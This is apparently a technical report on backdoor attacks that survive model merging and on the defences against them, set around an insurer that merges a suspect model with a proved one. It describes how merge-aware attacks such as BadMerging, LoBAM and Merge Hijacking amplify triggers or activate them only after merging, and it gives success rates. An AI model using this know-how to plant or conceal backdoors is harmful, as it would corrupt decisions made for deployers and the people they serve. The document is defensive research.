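BadMerging, the first attack designed for merging, works on this principle. Zhang and colleagues chose a small image patch that already pushed the pre-trained CLIP model towards the target label, then trained the suspect model to respond to the same patch. The patch therefore works both at a coefficient of 0, where it exploits the weakness in the pre-trained model, and at 1, where it sets off the response that the suspect model learned. Between 0 and 1, the merged model's internal representation of a triggered image moves gradually from one state to the other. Because the patch works at both ends, it also works at most coefficients in between, and the training takes those intermediate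 coefficients into account too.

Neither half of the design is enough on its own. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) after a six-task merge by task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3. In each column, the suspect model's own task was to sort images from the named collection into 100 classes.

| Attack | ASR, CIFAR100 | ASR, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor (BadNets) | 5.0% | 1.1% |
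| Patch that exploits the pre-trained model, no backdoor training | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Merge-aware training with an arbitrary patch | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Both together (BadMerging) | 98.1% | 100.0% |

The margin calculation explains why the two halves have a much larger effect together than separately. An image whose threshold was 0.6 needs both a higher s and a lower p to bring that threshold below 0.3, and most images seem to have needed both.

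Knowing more about the merge helped the attacker only slightly. Zhang and colleagues tried five merge rules on the CIFAR100 model, and the exact attack success rate ranged from 96.71% to 99.48%. For task arithmetic, it rose from 98.14% to 100% when they let the attacker see the honest models' task vectors in advance. The merged model's average accuracy on clean images was 76.4%, against 76.5% for a merge without the backdoor, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

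Adding honest models weakened the attack slightly. The attack success rate was 100% with two tasks, 98.14% with six and 92.52% with eight. The suspect model's coefficient in task arithmetic stayed at 0.3 throughout, so the drop came from the extra task vectors. These results therefore give little evidence about what happens at lower coefficients.

BadMerging can also target a task that the suspect model was never trained for. In one test, the suspect model was a general image classifier, and an honest contributor supplied the model for recognising traffic signs. The attack made the merged model label other traffic signs as stop signs, with a success rate of 99.06%. For the insurer, a suspect model trained to summarise customer emails could in principle compromise decisions about claims after a merge.

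### Why honest training does not remove the weakness

Pawlak and colleagues' distinction between injected and inherent triggers matters most here. They found injected triggers completely ineffective when no model in the merge was backdoored, but inherent triggers can work even then.

Such weaknesses are common in neural networks, and researchers usually study them as adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause mistakes. Adversarial examples often transfer to related models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a strong association between shared pre-training and this transfer. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) similarly argues that one piece of added text may defeat the safety training of many merged language models descended from the same base.

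Lowering the coefficient does not dilute an inherent weakness in the common ancestor, just as it does not dilute a backdoor planted there. A proof of training doesn't help either, because it establishes how the weights were produced, while the weakness is a property of the function they compute and can arise without any wrongdoing by the developer. A model could have an inherent trigger even with a complete proof chain from random initial weights and no poisoned examples in its training data.

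Honest fine-tuning can reduce the weakness, however, and the fine-tuning task seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested their CIFAR100 patch on a merge of only honest models, all trained on other tasks, such as recognising cars and pets. It succeeded 96.44% of the time. On an honest model fine-tuned for CIFAR100 itself, it succeeded 0.45% of the time. The corresponding patch for ImageNet100 succeeded 5.82% of the time on an honest ImageNet100 model. Training on the right task evidently makes a model favour the correct label strongly enough to outweigh the patch.

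So the insurer should want a proved model trained on claim letters or something very similar. A proved model trained for general use or for another job could do almost nothing to weaken a backdoor, even if its proof were flawless.

### One backdoored model among nine clean ones

A low ASR on the proved model alone is still not enough. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones. This was a hard test for the attacker because every clean model had learned the correct labels for the same task and the backdoored model's coefficient was only 0.1. A second experiment used five clean models and a coefficient of 0.2.

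| Attack | CIFAR100, a = 0.1 | CIFAR100, a = 0.2 | ImageNet100, a = 0.1 | ImageNet100, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| BadNets, strengthened | 12.2% | 100.0% | 29.5% | 100.0% |
| BadMerging | 27.3% | 34.9% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The 27.3% is far higher than the 0.45% that Zhang and colleagues measured on an honest CIFAR100 model. The figures come from separate experiments with different target classes, so they are not strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that p was positive and very small. The honest models classified nearly every triggered image correctly, but by such a thin margin that a tenth of the backdoored model's task vector was often enough to change the result. The ImageNet100 model also resisted the patch less well alone, and its merges did worse, which fits the same idea.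 An insurer who tried a trigger on the proved model would learn more from the score margins on those inputs than from an ASR of 0.45%.

To strengthen the attacks, Pawlak and colleagues treated backdoors as vectors and merged several into one that survived dilution better. This also worked for ordinary triggers. A plain BadNets patch had almost no effect at a coefficient of 0.2, while its strengthened version succeeded every time. Strengthening a backdoor raises s without lowering p, and the threshold for most images then seems to lie between 0.1 and 0.2. The coefficient of 0.2 chosen in the insurer's invented sweep would have failed completely against the strengthened patch. At 0.1, the strengthened BadMerging model lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

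The results depend heavily on the network. With ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, the ASR of ordinary BadMerging fell to 0.1% on CIFAR100 and 0.27% on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues suspect this is related to the size of the patch relative to the small squares into which that network divides an image. With ConvNeXt, a third kind of network, the ASR was 11% and 4%. The strengthened attack was more reliable, reaching 32% and 94% on ViT-L/14 and nearly 100% on ConvNeXt. When Zhang and colleagues merged ViT-L/14 with partners trained for other tasks, BadMerging lost only about 8 to 10 points. A large model may therefore be harder to attack, but mainly when its partners were trained for the same task.

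Backdoors of this type also resemble one another. The backdoor vectors of different BadMerging attacks on the same task had average cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for BadNets. Adding one attack's vector often raised the ASR of another. The effect was strong when the attacks differed only in their random seed or patch position, and weaker when they had different target labels or tasks. Adding a BadNets vector strengthened a BadMerging attack, but not the other way round.

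This means the insurer can't safely assume that a partner with a different backdoor is harmless. Suppose the proved model's developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned letters. If both models' backdoors exploit the same weakness in the ancestor and favour "pay", the proved model's backdoor could reinforce the other. There are only two labels, so separate attackers are quite likely to want the same one.

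### Attacks through adapters

Most people who publish fine-tuned models use LoRA adapters instead of training every weight, which weakens BadMerging. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack on CLIP with an adapter. The attack success rate after merging was 98.56% with full fine-tuning, 57.33% with an adapter, and 46.78% with a smaller adapter. The fully fine-tuned backdoored model was 129 units from the pre-trained weights, while the adapter versions were only 4 to 8 units away, so the backdoor's weight changes were much smaller before merging diluted them.

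LoBAM makes up for this by enlarging the part of the weight change that carries the backdoor while leaving the useful part alone. In the two-weight example, a coefficient of 0.25 reduced the backdoor vector from (0, 0.8) to (0, 0.2). If the attacker had published a model with a backdoor vector of (0, 3.2), the same coefficient would have left (0, 0.8), the original vector. In principle, an attacker who can guess the lowest coefficient that a victim would tolerate can compensate for it in advance.

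In merges of six CLIP models for different tasks, the LoBAM attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on the suspect model's own task under averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. This was true even though plain averaging gave the suspect model a coefficient of only one sixth. With just two models, Yin and colleagues measured success rates of 99% to 100%. Only AdaMerging, which learns separate coefficients from unlabelled data, made a visible difference. It reduced the success rate to between 74% and 86%, but with smaller CLIP models the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time.

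Exaggeration has limits, since it can expose the attacker or ruin the model. One LoBAM model was 57 units from the pre-trained weights, close to the 62 units of an honest, fully fine-tuned model, so that distance alone would not look odd. But it is several times the distance of an ordinary adapter in the same experiments. If a publisher says the suspect model is a LoRA fine-tune, the insurer could compare the size of its weight change with those of similar adapters. An attacker could avoid this check by claiming to have trained every weight.

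These experiments used image classifiers, and the honest partners were trained for other tasks. The published LoBAM results don't show how well the attack would work against a partner trained for the same task, the kind of partner the insurer should have.

### Language models

Image classifiers are still standard test models. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a defence paper, uses BadMerging and LoBAM as its two representative attacks. The insurer's models work with text, for which the evidence is newer and less consistent.

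In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, doing all fine-tuning with adapters. Their attack also strengthens the backdoor and aims to make it work on tasks the attacker has not seen. In the main tests, they merged a suspect model that detects paraphrases with two honest models, one that matches questions to answers and one that detects hate speech. After the merge, an ordinary backdoor had an ASR of zero, while Merge Hijacking had an ASR of 100% on all three tasks under task arithmetic and at least 89% under three other merging rules.

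The attack was weaker in more realistic conditions. Merging a backdoored maths model with one public programming model is closest to the insurer's case, because it involved only two models. The ASR was 97.4% on maths problems and 93.0% on programming problems. When Yuan and colleagues merged a backdoored model with two public maths models, the ASR was 81.2% on paraphrases and 76.8% on maths problems.

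Several features of the tests made it easier for the attack to succeed. The trigger was a rare word, and the attacker's goal was usually to make the model output one fixed word. The ASR was about 87% when the trigger was a whole sentence, 78% when it was an unusual sentence structure, and 55% when it was a pair of symbols. Longer target outputs also reduced the ASR. The fine-tuning sets had only 500 examples each. However, the attack was nearly as good at changing a correct label into a wrong one, with an ASR of about 96%, which is what an attacker would want from the insurer's model.

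Yuan and colleagues also varied the suspect model's share in a three-model merge. At low shares the ASR was low, but the merged model did little better than guess on the suspect model's task. At a share of 0.2 the ASR was already high, so apparently few shares would keep the skill and remove the backdoor. The insurer's position is somewhat better, because its proved model can also do the task and would not leave the merged model guessing.

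*Merge Hijacking* reports an ASR of zero for BadMerging on all three language models. However, Yuan and colleagues left out the search for a trigger that exploits the pre-trained model, which is half of the BadMerging design, and the attack failed even before merging. The result therefore doesn't show that inherent triggers are only a problem for images. They also tested a strong version of LoBAM, which had an ASR of 100% after merging, but the suspect model could no longer do its own task before merging, so nobody would have chosen it for its skill.

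The latest results are worse for the defender. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 170 merged language models and six merge rules. It found that LoBAM and Merge Hijacking did poorly on models that write text, whereas its own attack raised backdoor success from 20% to 100%. The low score for Merge Hijacking conflicts with the original paper's results. The difference may come from the tasks, since repeating one fixed word is easier than producing a whole response. Whatever the cause, defenders can no longer take much reassurance from the weak results of older attacks on language models.

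In October 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be inactive in the suspect model alone and become active after a merge. With such a model, the insurer's merge would activate the backdoor it was meant to weaken.

### One suspect and one proved partner

No published experiment has tested a merge-aware attack against a partner with a training proof. A proof does not change a model's weights, so the results of tests with honestly trained partners should also apply here, as long as the partner's task, the merge coefficient and the type of model are similar.

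Zhang and colleagues tested a very similar merge on image classifiers. They averaged two or more models fine-tuned for the same task, and BadMerging's attack success rate stayed above 90%. An equal average of one suspect model and one honest partner therefore gives little protection against this attack.

At lower coefficients, the best guide is Pawlak and colleagues' ten-model experiment, which in effect merged one suspect model with one very good partner, the average of the other nine. A single proved model would probably counteract the attacker's answer less strongly than that average did, so the 27% and 84% are more likely to be too low than too high for a merge with a single partner, attacked in the same way.

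The following table separates what researchers have shown for each type of model.

| Result | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A merge-aware backdoor survives with partners trained for other tasks | Yes | Yes |
| It survives an equal average with one partner trained for the same task | Yes | Not tested in these studies |
| It survives at a coefficient of 0.1 with partners trained for the same task | Yes, though not on every network | Not tested in these studies |
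| An inherent trigger makes a backdoor more resistant to merging | Yes | Not tested in these studies |
| A backdoor becomes active only after merging | Not tested in these studies | Yes |

The insurer's case falls in the gaps in the right-hand column. Text may be harder to attack than images in some ways and easier in others. An image patch can take almost any combination of colours, which gives an attacker a huge space to search, while a phrase has to consist of words and may look strange to a claims handler. But honest training can create a weakness in text as well as reduce one, as the BITE attack's label-related words showed. A proved claims model will have learned that some phrases usually appear in letters about claims the insurer pays, and an attacker who knows the business could guess a few of them.

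The choice of merge rule should also account for inherent triggers. Rules that keep the merged model close to the ancestor weaken ordinary backdoors, as TIES did in the six-task CLIP merge, but they also keep the ancestor's weaknesses. Without any backdoor training, the CIFAR100 patch had an ASR of 18.2% after task arithmetic and 52.3% after TIES. The insurer should therefore lower the suspect model's coefficient but not the proved model's. Coefficients of 0.1 for the suspect model and 0.9 for the proved one keep the merged model near a model that knows the task. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.3 would leave the merged model nearer the ancestor, where an inherent trigger is strongest.

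The protection from a low coefficient depends on who made the backdoor. A publisher who unknowingly trained on a poisoned public dataset will usually have produced an ordinary backdoor. The coefficient from the insurer's sweep is a reasonable limit for that kind, but not for a backdoor made by someone who planned for a merge. If the insurer thinks such a person might target it, even a coefficient of 0.1 is unproven for language models and a poor choice for some image classifiers.

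## Repairing and testing the merged model

Lowering the suspect model's coefficient weakens a backdoor and the useful skill together. A repair step aims to weaken the backdoor while losing less of the skill, usually through extra training on examples that the insurer knows to be clean. Such training does little to the backdoor by itself. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on 64 clean sentences from film reviews, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% for all seven backdoors tested. The models already classified most of these trigger-free sentences correctly, so the training probably barely changed the weights behind the backdoor.

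### Mixing first, then fine-tuning

Fine-mixing adds a merge before the training. It combines the backdoored model with the pre-trained BERT it was derived from, which the method assumes is clean. For each weight, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues picked one of the two models at random and copied its value, instead of averaging the two. In the two-weight example, one draw gives (1.6, 0.5), which has no backdoor, and another gives (1.0, 1.3), which has all of it. Over millions of weights, these differences average out. The best results on film reviews came from taking about a fifth of the weights from the backdoored model, which resembles a merge coefficient of 0.2. The mixed model is inaccurate at first, but fine-tuning on the 64 sentences recovers most of the lost accuracy.

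A second step targets backdoors in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. If the trigger is a rare word, much of the backdoor can be in that word's embedding, and fine-tuning on clean text leaves it alone because the word almost never appears there. The defender scores each word by measuring how far its embedding has moved from the ancestor's and dividing by the logarithm of the word's frequency. In one backdoored model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and all others were below 0.1. The defender then resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their original embeddings.

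Together, the two steps cut the average ASR on film reviews from 100% to 16.6%, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Training the original BERT on the same 64 sentences gave only 76.1% accuracy, so the repaired model had kept much of the backdoored model's ability to classify reviews.

The method did much worse on tasks that involve comparing two sentences. The table shows the hardest case on QNLI, the question-and-answer task, with a fixed sentence as the trigger. Before the repair, ASR was 100% and accuracy was 90.5%.

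| Clean examples | ASR after repair | Accuracy after repair | Accuracy of BERT trained only on those examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 86.0% | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 77.2% | 82.5% | 67.3% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| 512 | 21.9% | 80.3% | 75.2% |

Once the defender had enough data to suppress the backdoor, the repaired model was only five points better than one trained without the suspect model. The insurer could mix the suspect model with its proved model instead of the bare ancestor. That should preserve more accuracy, since the proved model is already trained for the task, but these experiments did not test it.

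### A learned path between two models

Averaging moves along the straight line between two models. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used a curve instead, and trained its shape on clean images. With end models w₁ and w₂, the points on the curve are

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t between 0 and 1

Here θ is a third set of weights that determines how the curve bends. Training adjusts θ to reduce the error on clean images at random points along the curve, and the defender then deploys one of those points.

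Zhao and colleagues trained both end models on the same poisoned images, so both had the same backdoor. Even so, using 2,500 clean images, the ASR for an image network on CIFAR-10 fell from nearly 100% to 1.1% at t = 0.1, with an accuracy of 88%. This drop is surprising because the coefficients at t = 0.1 are 0.81 for the first model, 0.18 for θ and 0.01 for the second model. The first backdoored model still makes up most of the merged model, so the drop must come from the trained weights in θ and not from dilution.

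With 50 clean images, the ASR was still only 2.5%, but accuracy dropped to 63%. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well against this backdoor. On photographs of house numbers, fine-tuning did far worse. With 250 images, both methods gave 89% accuracy, but the ASR was 63% after fine-tuning and 4.3% on the learned path.

The insurer could put its suspect and proved models at the two ends. It would then have to train θ, which has as many weights as either model. The evidence comes from small image networks, so the insurer would also be extrapolating far beyond it.

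### Masking suspicious weights

Another approach is to find the weights that a backdoor uses and set them back to the ancestor's values. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) does this with two masks, which are lists of the weights to reset. The first covers weights where the models' tasks interfere with each other. The second covers the weights that contribute most to the effect of a stand-in for the unknown trigger. The defender finds this stand-in by searching, on unlabelled images, for a small change to the input that most disturbs the merged model.

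Yang and colleagues merged six CLIP models for different tasks, and two of the models had a backdoor. The average ASR on the two affected tasks was 70.8% with the best ordinary merge rule and fell only to 64.5% with masking, but the results for the two tasks were very different.

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model | Best ordinary merge | Merge with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs (RESISC45) | 42.1% | 98.4% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
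| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 24.4% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 85.6% |

On the aerial photographs, the same trigger fooled a clean model 42.1% of the time, so the merge had already removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. On the satellite images, the backdoor survived both the merge and the repair. Without the clean model's figures, a tester would have seen only a mediocre result on the aerial photographs and a bad one on the satellite images.

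Masking worked better in a test closer to the insurer's case, with an extra clean model for each of the two affected tasks. The ASR was 29.5% with plain averaging and 24.5% with masking, which is about the same as the 24.8% average for clean models.

### Subtracting a known backdoor

The insurer can't obtain the suspect model's backdoor vector, but it can make another by training one model with a simple trigger and one without, then taking the difference between their weights. Pawlak and colleagues found that such a vector partly overlaps with those of unknown attacks, so subtracting it should weaken those attacks too.

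Suppose the hidden backdoor vector is (0, 0.8) and the known one points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.8. The best possible subtraction removes (0.38, 0.51) and leaves (−0.38, 0.29). The backdoor's change to the second weight shrinks by almost two thirds, but the first weight, which the backdoor had not changed, is now wrong by 0.38. In general, if the similarity is c, at least √(1 − c²) of the hidden vector's length remains. Pawlak and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.67 between BadMerging and BadNets vectors on ImageNet100, which would leave about three quarters of the length.

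The measured results are consistent with this. In a merge of one backdoored model with nine clean ones, subtraction cut BadMerging's attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet100 from 84% to between 65% and 67%, depending on the known trigger, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The strengthened attack's ASR stayed above 99%. On CIFAR100, subtraction cut the ordinary attack's ASR from 27.3% to 16.6% at best, and the strengthened attack's from 97.2% to 89.2%.

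The loss of accuracy may be small largely because of the nine clean models. When *From Parameters to Feature Space* tested the same defence on a merge of six models for different tasks, BadMerging still had an ASR of 64% and average accuracy fell by 21 points.

### Training an anti-backdoor model

The paper's own defence, published in June 2026, is Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM). It merges the backdoored merged model with one more model, trained specifically to resist triggers:

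θ_repaired = θ_ancestor + (1 − β)τ_merged + βτ_anti

where β is the new model's coefficient. The factor 1 − β shrinks the backdoor vector, so part of the effect is ordinary dilution.

To train the new model, the defender needs a substitute for the unknown trigger. A network turns each image into a list of features, and only some combinations of features affect the correct label. LFPM separates those combinations from the rest. The defender then trains an overlay for the images that greatly changes the other combinations but barely changes the ones that affect the label, much as a trigger patch would. The new model learns to classify images correctly despite the overlay. The training also reduces errors along the whole line between the two models, so the repair does not depend on one particular value of β.

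The paper compared several defences on the same six-task merge under the BadMerging attack. One of them, Path-Aware Minimization, comes from *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024).

| Defence | ASR | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% |
| Subtraction of a known backdoor | 64.2% | 42.9% |
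| Path-Aware Minimization | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% |

An attacker who knew about LFPM and trained against it raised the ASR only to 2.4%. Against LoBAM, the adapter attack, LFPM cut the ASR from 86.1% to 3.8%. These are the best published results against merge-aware attacks among the repairs discussed here, but accuracy fell by five points on average, with no change on CIFAR100 and a drop from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images. The overlay is also designed for images, so a text version would need a different substitute for the trigger.

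### Repairing models that generate images or text

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. A backdoored one produces the attacker's chosen image when the starting noise contains a trigger. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) describes a repair for merges of such models. The defender removes one block of one model's task vector at a time and measures how the merged model's response changes, both on normal inputs and on inputs with artificial disturbances. The defender treats a block as suspicious if removing it changes the response much more on disturbed inputs than on normal ones, if this holds at different merge coefficients, and if the block contributes little to normal image generation. The defender then shrinks the suspicious blocks towards the ancestor as strongly as possible without raising the error on a few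 clean images by more than 2%.

After this repair, none of the backdoors worked in any of 14 test merges, but only one merge tested the method on a serious backdoor it had not been tuned on. A plain average had already reduced the ASR to zero in ten of the merges and to 0.2% in an eleventh. The other three still had ASRs of 48% to 100% after plain averaging, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues had used two of them to tune the method's settings. In a comparison on one of the tuning cases, shrinking every block equally also reduced the ASR to zero and gave slightly better images, so the elaborate scoring may not be necessary.

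For text, a defender can leave the weights alone and correct the output as the model writes it. Yuan and colleagues tested their Merge Hijacking attack against CleanGen, which runs a reference model alongside the merged one and replaces words that look suspicious by comparison. When the backdoor made the model write a fixed sequence, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero. When the backdoor flipped labels, it fell only from about 96% to between 70% and 72%. Accuracy on hate speech dropped from 84.2% to 61.0%. The reference model had been trained to sort news, and a proved claims model might do better.

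The repairs differ a lot in what they require.

| Repair | Clean data in the tests | Other models | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-mixing | 64 to 512 labelled examples | Common ancestor | Short fine-tuning |
| Learned path | 50 to 2,500 labelled images | A second model or a fine-tuned copy | A full set of weights for the curve |
| Masking | Unlabelled images | Common ancestor and several task models | Masks and merge coefficients |
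| Subtraction | One labelled dataset | None | One clean and one backdoored model |
| LFPM | 10,000 images | Common ancestor | One anti-backdoor model |
| DiffSafeMerge | 4 to 8 unlabelled images | Common ancestor | None |
| CleanGen | None | A reference model during every use | None |

Fine-mixing is the most practical starting point for the insurer, which has labelled letters, a text classifier and a common ancestor. Its record is weakest on harder tasks and against attackers who expect a merge, which is where the insurer would need it most. The insurer should test the model after any repair, and a proof of the merge would have to cover the repair as well.

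### Planting backdoors to test the whole procedure

The coefficient sweep tested the merge on backdoors planted in copies of the suspect model. A final test, which includes the repair, should also use a comparable model that the insurer fine-tunes from the common ancestor on its own letters, with a planted backdoor. The insurer can then train a clean twin on the same letters with the same settings but no poison. If both models go through the same merge and repair, any ASR in the planted version beyond the twin's comes from the planted backdoor.

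With a comparable model, the insurer can also test backdoors that are harder to remove. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found that backdoors are usually harder to remove when the attacker poisons the original fine-tuning than when they are added to a finished clean model. With a fixed sentence as the trigger and 64 clean examples, the ASR on QNLI after repair was 86.0% for backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning and 31.4% for those added later. The stand-ins in the sweep had the easier type, so the coefficient it suggested may be too high. The insurer should still keep those stand-ins in the test, because its own model will probably be less accurate than the suspect and may hold a backdoor less strongly.

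The planted backdoors should cover several types of attack:

- a rare word and an ordinary phrase
- synonyms or words that already suggest "pay"
- a direct edit to the weights
- a phrase that already pushes the ancestor towards "pay", reinforced by training
- a backdoor with an enlarged weight change, as in LoBAM

The insurer merges each planted model and the clean twin with the proved model, using exactly the planned settings, including the merge rule, coefficient, number format and repair. It then measures the attack success rate (ASR) of each trigger in the merged models.

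It should compare the planted model and the control letter by letter. Suppose that out of 1,000 triggered letters, the control wrongly passes 60 and the planted model 80. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of letters, that difference could easily be chance. But if they were tested on the same letters and both passed 50 of them, then only the control passed another 10 and only the planted model passed another 30. If the backdoor had no effect, those 40 letters should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time.

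A low ASR may also mean that the backdoor is weak rather than gone. Min and colleagues took image models repaired with several standard methods and briefly retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor returned within five passes over the data, with an average ASR of about 82% for one leading repair method and 85% for another. Clean models retrained the same way kept a low ASR. Min and colleagues could also reactivate backdoors without retraining by making small changes to the triggered images.

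The insurer can run this check on its planted models and the control. The check matters if the insurer plans to keep training the deployed model on new claims. A fraudster could send a few honest claims containing the trigger phrase, which the insurer would rightly pay, and training on them would then help revive the backdoor.

### Testing the actual models

Next, the insurer tests the real suspect model before the merge and the real merged model afterwards, using both ordinary letters and letters with candidate triggers. Some candidates can come from published attacks, and others from the insurer's own business, such as set phrases that often appear in paid claims. Candidates can also come from the embedding score in Fine-mixing, which picks out words whose embeddings have moved unusually far from the ancestor's.

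The insurer should compare both results for each candidate, because a merge can activate a backdoor, as in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*.

| Suspect model alone | Merged model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the trigger | No response | The merge or repair weakened the backdoor. |
| Responds | Responds | The backdoor survived, or the proved model shares the weakness. |
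| No response | Responds | The merge activated a backdoor or created a new weakness. |
| No response | No response | There is no evidence of a backdoor with this trigger. |

"Responds" means that the trigger changes decisions more often than it does in the clean control.

Capability tests should cover each type of claim separately, since an average can hide a loss like the one on satellite images under LFPM. If the merged model can also write text, the insurer needs to test refusals with harmful requests that the model should refuse and similar-sounding harmless ones that it should answer. The insurer should run the harmful requests with and without the candidate triggers, because a model with a merge-activated backdoor would still refuse them when the trigger is absent.

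### What zero failures can show

Suppose the insurer takes 300 letters that the merged model correctly sends to an investigator, adds one trigger to each, and finds that none of the decisions changes. If the true failure rate for such letters is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

With no failures in 300 letters, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of letters, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 letters with no failures. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

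Zhang, Guo and colleagues similarly report upper limits on the attack success rate. They saw no successful attacks in 3,072 generated images per condition on one dataset and none in 768 on the other. A slightly more cautious formula gave upper limits of 0.125% and 0.498%.

The trials have to be independent. If the insurer makes its 300 letters by putting the trigger in ten different places in each of 30 originals, and the position makes no difference, it has only 30 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. Testing many triggers also increases the chance that at least one limit is wrong. For 20 triggers, the insurer would need about 600 letters for each trigger to claim with 95% confidence that all 20 failure rates are below 1%.

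Each limit applies only to the kind of input that the insurer sampled. A backdoored model with an ASR of 100% could pass a test on 300 ordinary letters, or 300 million, if none contained its trigger. An attacker, however, would deliberately send a letter that contains the trigger.

Sampling triggers instead of letters does not solve the problem. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 900 million ordered pairs. If the insurer tried 300 random pairs and none worked, it could conclude that fewer than about 1% of pairs work. Almost nine million pairs could still work, and an attacker needs only one. Trying 10,000 pairs would cover about 0.001% of them, and there are far more possible four-word triggers like "with warm harvest greetings". Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some specially constructed networks, no practical test can find the backdoor.

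The planted-backdoor test measures how well the procedure works against backdoors of known types and strengths, regardless of their exact wording. The results are informative about the real backdoor only if it resembles one of the planted ones.

### Signs of a bad merge

An ASR clearly above the clean control is the most direct warning. The insurer should first try the trigger on the proved model alone. If it works there too, the two models probably share a weakness, and lowering the suspect model's coefficient will not help. If it fails there, the insurer can lower that coefficient, add another clean partner or strengthen the repair, and then repeat the test with fresh letters. If the insurer has discovered a real trigger, it can fine-tune the merged model on correctly labeled letters that contain it. In Min and colleagues' tests, this was the repair that kept the ASR low even after retraining.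 Doing the same with a planted trigger would spoil the test, because the model would learn to ignore that trigger while the real backdoor remained.

If the results change sharply with the coefficient, the merge is close to a threshold. In one DiffSafeMerge case, the ASR was 100% with the repair at half strength, 0.7% at three quarters and zero at full strength. Calibrating with 16 clean images also returned the ASR to 100%, although the method had worked with fewer. A slightly stronger backdoor could have the same effect as a slightly weaker repair. The insurer should choose a coefficient well below the jump, and test smaller steps and several random seeds around it. *From Parameters to Feature Space* averages the ASR over the whole line between two models, which allows merges to be compared without relying on one favourable point.

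Lost capability is easier to see. If the clean control has lost as much, the merge or the repair caused the loss, and the insurer should check the tokenizers, the ancestor and the accuracy along the line between the models. Fine-tuning on clean letters may then restore the capability, but the insurer has to repeat the backdoor tests afterward. It should also fine-tune the proved model alone on the same letters. If that model does about as well as the merged one, the suspect model no longer contributes enough to justify its risk.

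## Proving the merge and stating what is assured

An insurer that merges two models on its own computers needs no proof that it merged them correctly. Anyone else who holds both sets of weights can repeat the merge and compare the results. A proof is useful when an outsider, such as a regulator, has to rely on the merged model but the proved model's developer wants to keep its weights private.

In that case the merged weights have to stay private too. The suspect model is a public download, so anyone who knows the merged weights and the coefficient can calculate the proved model's weights. In the two-weight example with a = 0.25, the first weight is 1.45 in the merged model and 1.6 in the suspect model, so the proved model's first weight is (1.45 − 0.25 × 1.6) / 0.75 = 1.4. The insurer therefore has to convince the regulator using commitments alone.

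### Adding up weights inside commitments

Pedersen commitments make this cheap if the merge is a fixed weighted average. In whole numbers, the suspect model is (16, 13) and the proved model is (14, 3). A coefficient of 0.25 means one part suspect to three parts proved:

1 × (16, 13) + 3 × (14, 3) = (58, 22)

Dividing by 4 for the parts and by 10 for the encoding gives (1.45, 0.55). With 5 and 7 as the random numbers, the two commitments are

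C_S = h⁵ · g₁¹⁶ · g₂¹³

C_P = h⁷ · g₁¹⁴ · g₂³

The regulator sees only C_S and C_P. It cubes the second and multiplies:

C_S · C_P³ = h²⁶ · g₁⁵⁸ · g₂²²

This is a commitment to the merged weights, and the regulator has computed it without seeing the proved model's weights. If the insurer uses 26 as the merged model's random number, the regulator only has to compare two values. If the insurer picks a new random number, it must also give a short proof that the two commitments differ only in the exponent of h. An insurer that secretly deployed the unmerged suspect model would have to open the commitment to (64, 52) instead of (58, 22), which the scheme makes infeasible.

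In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) arrange each set of weights as a matrix and make one commitment per row. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 commitments, so the regulator could check its merge with 4,096 short calculations. Committing to a model takes about two minutes per billion parameters on one GPU, and the merged model's commitments can be calculated from those of the two original models. The paper does not discuss merging, but the method should carry over if both models' commitments use the same public elements, layout and scale.

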